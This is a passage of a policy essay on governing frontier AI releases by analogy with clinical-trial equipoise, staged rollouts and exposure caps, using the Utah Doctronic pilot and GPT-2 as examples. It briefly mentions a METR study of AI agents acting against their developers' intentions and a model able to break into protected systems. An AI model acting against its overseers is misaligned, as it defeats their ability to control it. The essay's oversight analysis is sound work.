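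Independence is harder to compare. CTTI advises monitoring committees to meet at a neutral location and to have little contact with the sponsor outside formal sessions. Embedded assessors, however, have to spend months in the company's offices because nobody gives them a finished table of results by arm. They will get to know the people they are judging, and some may later want jobs at the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends cooling-off periods for people moving between auditor and company in either direction, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

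An evaluator's funding matters too. METR relies on donations, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Sponsors commonly pay members of monitoring committees too, so payment alone doesn't disqualify an evaluator. But those members usually have other careers, while a specialist evaluator that loses its access may have little other work.

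The companies have fought hardest over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). How much redactions matter depends on the subject of the study. Early in 2026, METR studied the risk that AI agents inside four companies would act against their developers' intentions. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report said so. The later study of research speed came much closer to commercial secrets.

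Monitoring committees also keep secrets, but mainly to protect the comparison, and researchers normally publish the results when the trial ends. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If one proved too dangerous to release, the public might never learn why, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full report.

### Advice with nobody behind it

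Rosenbacke and colleagues object that an evaluator with a desk and a right to publish is still only an auditor. Bank supervisors can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and everyone knows the next step in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose the same system for AI, in which a named person outside the company could stop a training run above a set size, a release above a set level of capability, or the use of autonomous agents outside a sealed environment.

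A monitoring committee can't stop a trial either, so this is a stricter requirement than medicine imposes. But the committee's advice is effective largely because regulators and ethics committees may act on it even if the sponsor rejects it, and because the sponsor needs the regulator's approval to sell the drug. Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Foundation's safety committee, but it has no formal route beyond that. Compared with a monitoring committee, AI assessors most lack an outside authority that can act on their advice.

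The power to stop isn't enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator, which worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed. Contracts bind only the companies that sign them, so they propose that the stops take effect only once enough companies have joined. As a first step, they ask each company only to publish who can stop what, with a name, a date, a number that others can check, and an honest statement of whether anyone has ever tested the stop. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions and so might profit from the idea, but a company could publish this information with little effort.

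Internal auditors could check whether a company's release reviews can actually block a release, and whether anyone overrides them. Gomez and colleagues expect conclusions about such procedures to stay valid much longer than conclusions about a model. They cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so by the time of the next yearly audit, the previous audit of a model would be about three releases out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold. This suits equipoise well, since a judgment about one version doesn't necessarily apply to the next.

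### Who has to prove what?

Even a perfectly independent judge needs a rule for what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. American drug law has had more than one. In 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people because its maker had dissolved the drug in a poisonous liquid without testing whether it was safe. A 1938 law required companies to show that new drugs were safe, but let them start selling after 60 days if the FDA raised no objection. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day wait each time. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects. Since 1962, companies have had to show that a new drug works and is safe, and wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

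The maker of an AI system should arguably bear the burden of proof, because it profits from the system, holds most of the evidence and can most easily produce more. This argument seems even stronger for frontier models, because outsiders see so little of the evidence. But nobody could show that a general-purpose model is effective in all its uses or that its chance of causing a catastrophe is zero. A regulator is also more likely to be blamed for a harm it allowed than for a benefit it delayed, so it has a reason to keep asking for more evidence.

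The AI bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026, which Politico published in October, took nearly the opposite approach. It would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Allowing release by default has advantages. Most software does no serious harm, small developers can't afford years of studies, and officials who can forbid a product without giving reasons may abuse that power.

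American law treats dietary supplements somewhat similarly. Under a 1994 law, a company can sell most of them without approval, and the government must prove that a product is unsafe. The FDA first proposed limits on ephedra, a herbal stimulant, in 1997. It banned ephedra supplements only in 2004, after reports of about 155 deaths.

"Imminent" is the most troublesome word in the bill. The possible flaw in the hospitals' dosing system might not appear for years, so a court would probably not call it imminent, even though a year of testing would have saved more lives on average than immediate release. The government would also have to prove its case with evidence that the developer holds.

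In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a compromise in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Certification would be voluntary and would protect developers from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Ball would certify companies rather than models because developers may update a model almost every week. Several bodies would compete, which could reveal better ways to check developers but would also let developers seek out the most lenient body, a risk Ball includes safeguards against. The least careful companies could also choose not to join, and the fear of lawsuits may or may not restrain them.

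Under equipoise, the burden of proof would shift as the evidence changed. Before a trial, the developer should have to show that the test is contained and that informed experts see a real case for the system. During the trial, the developer should still have to justify any wider release, but critics should have to name a mechanism or a precedent for the harm they fear and say what result would satisfy them. Once open-minded experts no longer prefer the alternative, anyone who wants to withhold the system should have to explain why. By that standard, a city like Phoenix would now have to justify a ban on Waymo's current service, while Tesla would still have to justify a large expansion of its service.

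When experts remain divided and no available test could settle the matter, the burden of proof should depend on whether anyone could correct a mistake. A company that offers a model through its own servers can withdraw it within hours, so it deserves some benefit of the doubt unless the model could cause catastrophic harm before then. A company that wants to publish the same model's weights should have to provide much stronger evidence that it is safe, because the company can't take the weights back once others have downloaded them.

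## What would a staged release governed by equipoise require?

A company that can withdraw its system within hours can release it to a few people, see what happens and then release it to more. Many developers already do something like this. Equipoise would add rules for when each stage may begin, what to measure during it, and when somebody has to stop it, reverse it or move on to the next.

Drug companies have long tested drugs in stages. *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* describes three: phase I trials test safety and dose, phase II trials test whether the drug seems to work, and phase III trials compare it with standard care. Ethics committees traditionally expect equipoise in phase III but not in phase I, when nobody knows enough about the drug to compare it with anything. Hospital researchers have proposed similar phases for AI, beginning with software that runs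 silently and ending with monitoring after release.

Some drug trials now merge phases II and III, which makes it hard to say when equipoise should exist or how to explain the uncertainty to patients who join between the two phases. Other trials run for years and keep adding new treatments, so the standard care in their control group can go out of date. An AI system that spreads gradually while its developer keeps updating it has both problems. A staged release would therefore require someone to reassess equipoise before each stage, comparing the system with the best alternative available at the time.

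### What a cap does

An exposure cap limits how many people or uses a system may reach at a given stage. It puts fewer lives at risk, but it doesn't by itself improve the balance of expected benefit and harm. In the hospital dosing example, one expert saw a 10 per cent chance that the system had a flaw that would kill 10,000 people. Over ten years, that expert expects the system to save 800 lives and cause 1,000 deaths. If only 1 per cent of wards use it, the figures are 8 and 10, so the expected harm to patients in those wards still exceeds the benefit.

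The small stage is worth running only for what the hospitals learn from it before the next stage. Suppose they use the system in 1 per cent of wards for a year. If there is a flaw, it has a 60 per cent chance of appearing that year. If it appears, it kills 100 people and the hospitals abandon the system. The stage loses about five lives on average, but the whole plan saves about 272, whereas releasing the system everywhere at once would lose 200. If the stage could not reveal the flaw, the plan would lose about 279 lives, which is worse than immediate release.

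The patients in those wards bear the loss of five lives for everyone else's benefit, which is the kind of sacrifice Freedman wanted to rule out. Extra protection can prevent this sacrifice. If a pharmacist checks every dose during the stage and catches nine dangerous errors in ten, the expected deaths from the flaw fall from 6 to 0.6, while the system saves 0.8 lives. The patients are then slightly better off on average, and the stage still reveals the flaw.

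A cap also has to limit whatever causes the harm. Limiting the number of users works against mistakes that affect one user at a time, but it does little if a single criminal could use the model to attack a thousand hospitals. This is why Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos as well as how many people could.

### How fast can a release grow?

By the rule of three, n uses without a failure leave a failure rate of up to about 3/n plausible. If the next stage is g times as large, the average number of failures in it could be as high as

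(3/n) × gn = 3g.

A tenfold step therefore risks up to 30 failures and a doubling up to 6, however long the clean record is. (If all the earlier stages count towards the record, later steps risk about 27 and 3.) But growing from 1,000 uses to a million takes ten doublings or three tenfold steps, so if each step lasts a month, doubling delays the full benefit by seven months. That delay may be worthwhile if the failures are fatal overdoses, but not if they are needless phone calls.

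The figures of 30 and 6 are upper limits, but a clean record alone gives little reason to expect far fewer failures. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone with no prior opinion should expect only a 1 in 11 chance that a stage ten times as large as the record will pass without a failure. Confidence in a larger stage has to come partly from other evidence, such as checks of the design.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how much other evidence it takes. Let P be the probability, judged before anyone uses the system, that it has no fault capable of causing the accident in question. If it does have such a fault, it fails with some unknown probability q at each use. After n clean uses, the chance that the next m uses will also be clean is

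[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ].

Because nobody knows q, they use the value that gives the lowest answer. That value lies somewhere in the middle, because if q were very high, the fault would probably have appeared already, and if it were very low, the fault would hardly matter in the next stage.

Suppose P is 82 per cent, which leaves an 18 per cent probability that the system is faulty, and the next stage is as large as all past use. In the worst case, the fault had about a 48 per cent chance of causing no failure so far. The clean record then lowers the probability that the system is faulty to about 9 per cent. A faulty system would have about a 52 per cent chance of failing in the next stage, so the overall chance of an accident in that stage is 9 per cent times 52 per cent, or 5 per cent.

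| Next stage, compared with all past use | P needed for a 90% chance of no accident | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth as large | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Half as large | 52% | 72% | 93% |
| Equal | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| Twice as large | 77% | 88% | 97% |
| Five times as large | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| Ten times as large | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| A hundred times as large | 89% | 95% | 99% |

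A record without failures greatly increases confidence in a small expansion of the release. If the next stage is much larger than the record, say a hundred times, the record adds almost no confidence, so engineers must already be about as confident as they want to be.

An accident-free record also justifies confidence for less time when the fleet is growing. With a P of 92 per cent, a fleet of constant size that has gone a year without an accident has a 95 per cent chance of going five more years without one. If the fleet has grown steadily from nothing and continues to do so, it has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding an accident for only about the next 17 months.

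Bishop and colleagues think a high P is plausible for simple vehicles in mines and factories. For cars on public roads, they would use the method only in the early period and replace the belief that no fault exists with a belief that failures are too rare to matter at that scale. The method also assumes that neither the system nor its surroundings change, and one accident destroys the confidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites later work that carries evidence over to a new version when engineers have reason to expect an improvement.

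Hardly anyone would say there is an 82 per cent chance that a large language model has no dangerous fault. The method is therefore more useful for a simple safeguard around the model, such as the program that caps doses.

### Nine requirements

Equipoise and the arithmetic of growth together suggest nine requirements for a staged release. None of them works in every case.

| Requirement | Reason | A case where it fails |
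|---|---|---|
| A stated use and comparator | Experts need to know what the system should do better than | A general-purpose model whose users choose the use |
| Real uncertainty among informed experts | If the answer is known, some people get the worse option for nothing | The developer keeps the best evidence secret |
| A stage that can reduce the uncertainty | Otherwise it only adds risk or delay | A disaster that might happen once in 300 years |
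| An exposure cap | It limits the harm done before anyone notices | One user can do all the damage |
| Separate boundaries for benefit, ordinary harm and severe harm | Each takes a different amount of evidence | A severe event that also happens without the system |
| The ability to withdraw | Stopping the release must stop the harm | Anyone can download the model and keep it |
| Independent monitoring | The developer gains from a favourable reading of the results | The developer can refuse to share data |
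| Notice, and consent where possible | People should know about risks that others impose on them | A cyclist who knows about the robotaxis but can't avoid them |
| A duty to expand when the system crosses the benefit boundary | A cap can deny people something better | The next group differs from the people already studied |

A screening service that tests mammogram software could set its benefit boundary with an ordinary stopping rule based on interval cancers, which take two years to appear. It could pause the release if the software recalled many more healthy women, which would show within months. It could stop immediately if the software attached a result to the wrong woman's record. Combining all three measures into a single score would let many small benefits obscure the first sign of serious harm.

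The boundary for severe harm should depend on whether the system caused the event and whether other copies could do the same. If any severe event ended a release, no large release would survive, because some severe events would have happened anyway. Robotaxis will be in fatal crashes, just as some infants in the placebo arm of a vaccine trial develop a bowel obstruction. If the cause is unclear, the service can pause while investigators look for it.

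Promising early results can also make the next stage harder to run. In cancer research, patients who have heard about a successful phase II trial may refuse to join the next trial or drop out if they are assigned to standard care. If the early results also convince well-informed experts, the service should expand the release. If they convince only the public, the service still needs a comparison group and has to explain why.

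van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, treats the introduction of any new technology as an experiment on society and sets 16 conditions for running one responsibly. Several match the requirements above, including containment, monitoring, deliberate scaling up and the ability to stop. Van de Poel rejects individual consent as a general rule because many technological risks are collective, so each person affected could veto a project however much it benefited others. Instead, people should be informed, a democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment, and those affected should be able to influence it and withdraw from it. Further conditions protect vulnerable people and require a fair distribution of risks, so that a majority can't simply sacrifice a few.

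The right to withdraw is the hardest of these to honour. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies the framework to AI at work, where an employee who refuses to use a new system may risk their job. If people can't leave, the approving body should demand stronger evidence before approving the stage.

Van de Poel also draws on a dilemma described by David Collingridge, a writer on technology policy. While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, they may depend on it too heavily to change it. If the screening service dismisses its second readers during the first stage, it can switch the software off when it fails but can't return to the old system. It should keep enough readers to go back until the software crosses the benefit boundary, although paying for both the readers and the software will reduce the savings.

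None of the 16 conditions requires anyone to expand a successful experiment. The Declaration of Helsinki, a code of ethics for medical research, comes closer with its provision that participants should have access to a successful treatment after the trial. Equipoise supports a broader duty, because once no open-minded expert would choose current practice, keeping the cap also denies the better option to people outside the trial. The release agreement could give the regulator 60 days to raise the cap or publish its reasons for refusing. The duty should cover only the next stage, since experts may still disagree about other hospitals or a much larger scale. The company would not have to sell to more people, because on MacKay's argument that obligation falls mainly on the government or health service.

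### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has come close to running a release of this kind. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's AI system to renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. Doctronic argues that Utah has too few primary care doctors and that easier renewals would help people take their medicine consistently. The agreement lists 192 permitted drugs and excludes controlled substances. Patients learn that they are dealing with an AI, give their consent and can ask for a doctor at any point.

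Doctors review the system's renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards, so this is the first phase in which patients depend on the AI's own judgment. After that, doctors check 5 to 10 per cent of decisions each month. If they found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent, which would mean 12 dangerous renewals among the next 1,000. Bishop and colleagues' method requires a P of about 91 per cent for a 95 per cent chance of no dangerous renewals in a stage four times as large as the one before it.

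The original quota of 250 patients was also small for such a long list of drugs, at barely more than one patient per drug. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs must now have 250 prescriptions of its own before it can advance, and the office must approve the move. The state has also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms. Changes made after a pilot has started usually call for suspicion, but these made the test stricter.

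Results from the first five months appeared in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and that the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91 per cent of them. Either the first or a second doctor agreed with 97 per cent, but this figure could not be lower than 91 per cent because it required only one doctor's approval. The system referred the other 28 per cent of cases to a doctor, according to TechTarget. According to slides from the State of Utah, doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and most disagreements involved mild risks.

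These are encouraging signs about ordinary errors, although the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. Agreement with doctors is also a poor measure of benefit, because a system that correctly overruled a doctor would score worse. After about three months, the office's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit, since most outcome measures belonged to later phases. None of the benchmarks for the three phases measures whether patients take their medicine more regularly. Doctronic promised a yearly review of clinical outcomes, but the agreement lasted only 12 months.

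The agreement also names benchmarks but sets no passing scores. Utah has been more exact in newer pilots that let AI start a treatment, such as one for mild acne. There, two doctors must approve every prescription at first. The company can apply for lighter review only after the system's decisions have matched doctors' at least 95 per cent of the time over hundreds of cases, and only if it never missed a rule that should have stopped it. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing everything. This sets a clear boundary for severe harm and returns the system to an earlier stage without ending the pilot.

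The monitoring had a poor start. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of Doctronic's agreement with the state only after it was made, and in April it called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That was a good answer about the danger at the time, but it did not address the board's exclusion from the decision. The board has since set up a working group that discusses new proposals with the office.

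Utah's rules are weakest on what happens after a pilot succeeds. A pilot can't advance if it misses a benchmark, but the state doesn't have to do anything when it meets one, and either side may end the agreement at any time for any reason. A pilot can last at most three years, including extensions. After that, only the legislature or the responsible agency can change the underlying rule. Even if prescription renewals by AI turned out to be safer than renewals by doctors, patients could lose access to them when the pilot ended.

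### Driverless permits and GPT-2

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and operating them commercially. This lets the state move a company back to an earlier stage. After the Cruise crash of October 2023, it limited Cruise to testing with safety drivers.

The department had also capped exposure two months earlier. After a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in August, it asked the company to halve its fleet, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. The cap could not prevent the October crash, because one car was enough to cause it, but it limited how many cars could repeat the mistake before the state reacted. The department imposed the cap only after the August collision, whereas a release governed by equipoise would have tied the size of the fleet to the evidence from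 the start.

OpenAI used a different kind of stage in 2019 for its language model GPT-2, releasing progressively larger versions. According to the company's account, quoted in *Staged release*, it published a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Nothing limited how many people could use each version, because anyone could download the weights.

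The stages gave OpenAI time to see how people used the weaker models before it published the strongest, but observing the weaker models could not reveal an ability that only the largest model had. OpenAI could have cancelled the November release, but it couldn't have recalled the three earlier versions if one of them had proved harmful.

*Staged release* notes that the term has since become vaguer. When a company keeps the weights and offers access through its own servers, the term may mean releasing a weaker version first, or starting with fewer users or features. The post's author doubts that this matters much while each model is only slightly better than the last, but thinks it will matter more once small advances could enable catastrophic misuse. OpenAI's finding that Astra can break into many well-protected systems suggests that this is now the case, at least for hacking.

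### Where stages fail

Some harms appear only at scale. Criminals have little reason to study software that ten clinics use, and a few robotaxis can't cause a traffic jam across a city. A regulator can expose some of these harms by choosing the stages carefully. An early stage could spread the dosing system thinly across many hospitals, to find out which patients and machines it handles badly. A later one could put it in every ward of a single region, to find out what happens when local pharmacists get out of practice at calculating doses. Neither stage would reveal a failure that happens only when all the country's hospitals overload a shared server. Engineers would have to prevent that by design, such as by giving each region its own server.

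Open weights are harder, because publishing them removes both the cap and the ability to withdraw. A company can offer the model through its own servers first and publish it later, but the earlier record helps much less than it seems to. Future use has no limit, so the step resembles the last row of Bishop and colleagues' table, where the clean record adds almost nothing. People who download the model can also remove the filters that were in place during that earlier period. The company should therefore test a version without safeguards before it publishes anything. If even that version could do little serious harm, the release may be justified by benefits such as letting clinics run the model without sending patients' records elsewhere and letting outside researchers examine it. If experts reasonably disagree about whether it could help someone cause a catastrophe, the company can keep the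 model on its own servers while they try to settle the question.

Stages can also become a formality. A company may announce the dates of every stage in advance and sign contracts that depend on the last one, which creates strong pressure to avoid a bad result in the middle. Utah's office says that its pilots advance on evidence and not on a schedule, but that principle is hard to apply to a benchmark with no pass mark. Regulators could make the problem easier to spot by publishing the boundary before each stage begins and the result and decision after it ends. Outsiders could then check each approval against its boundary to see whether a long run of approvals came from good systems or a lax regulator.
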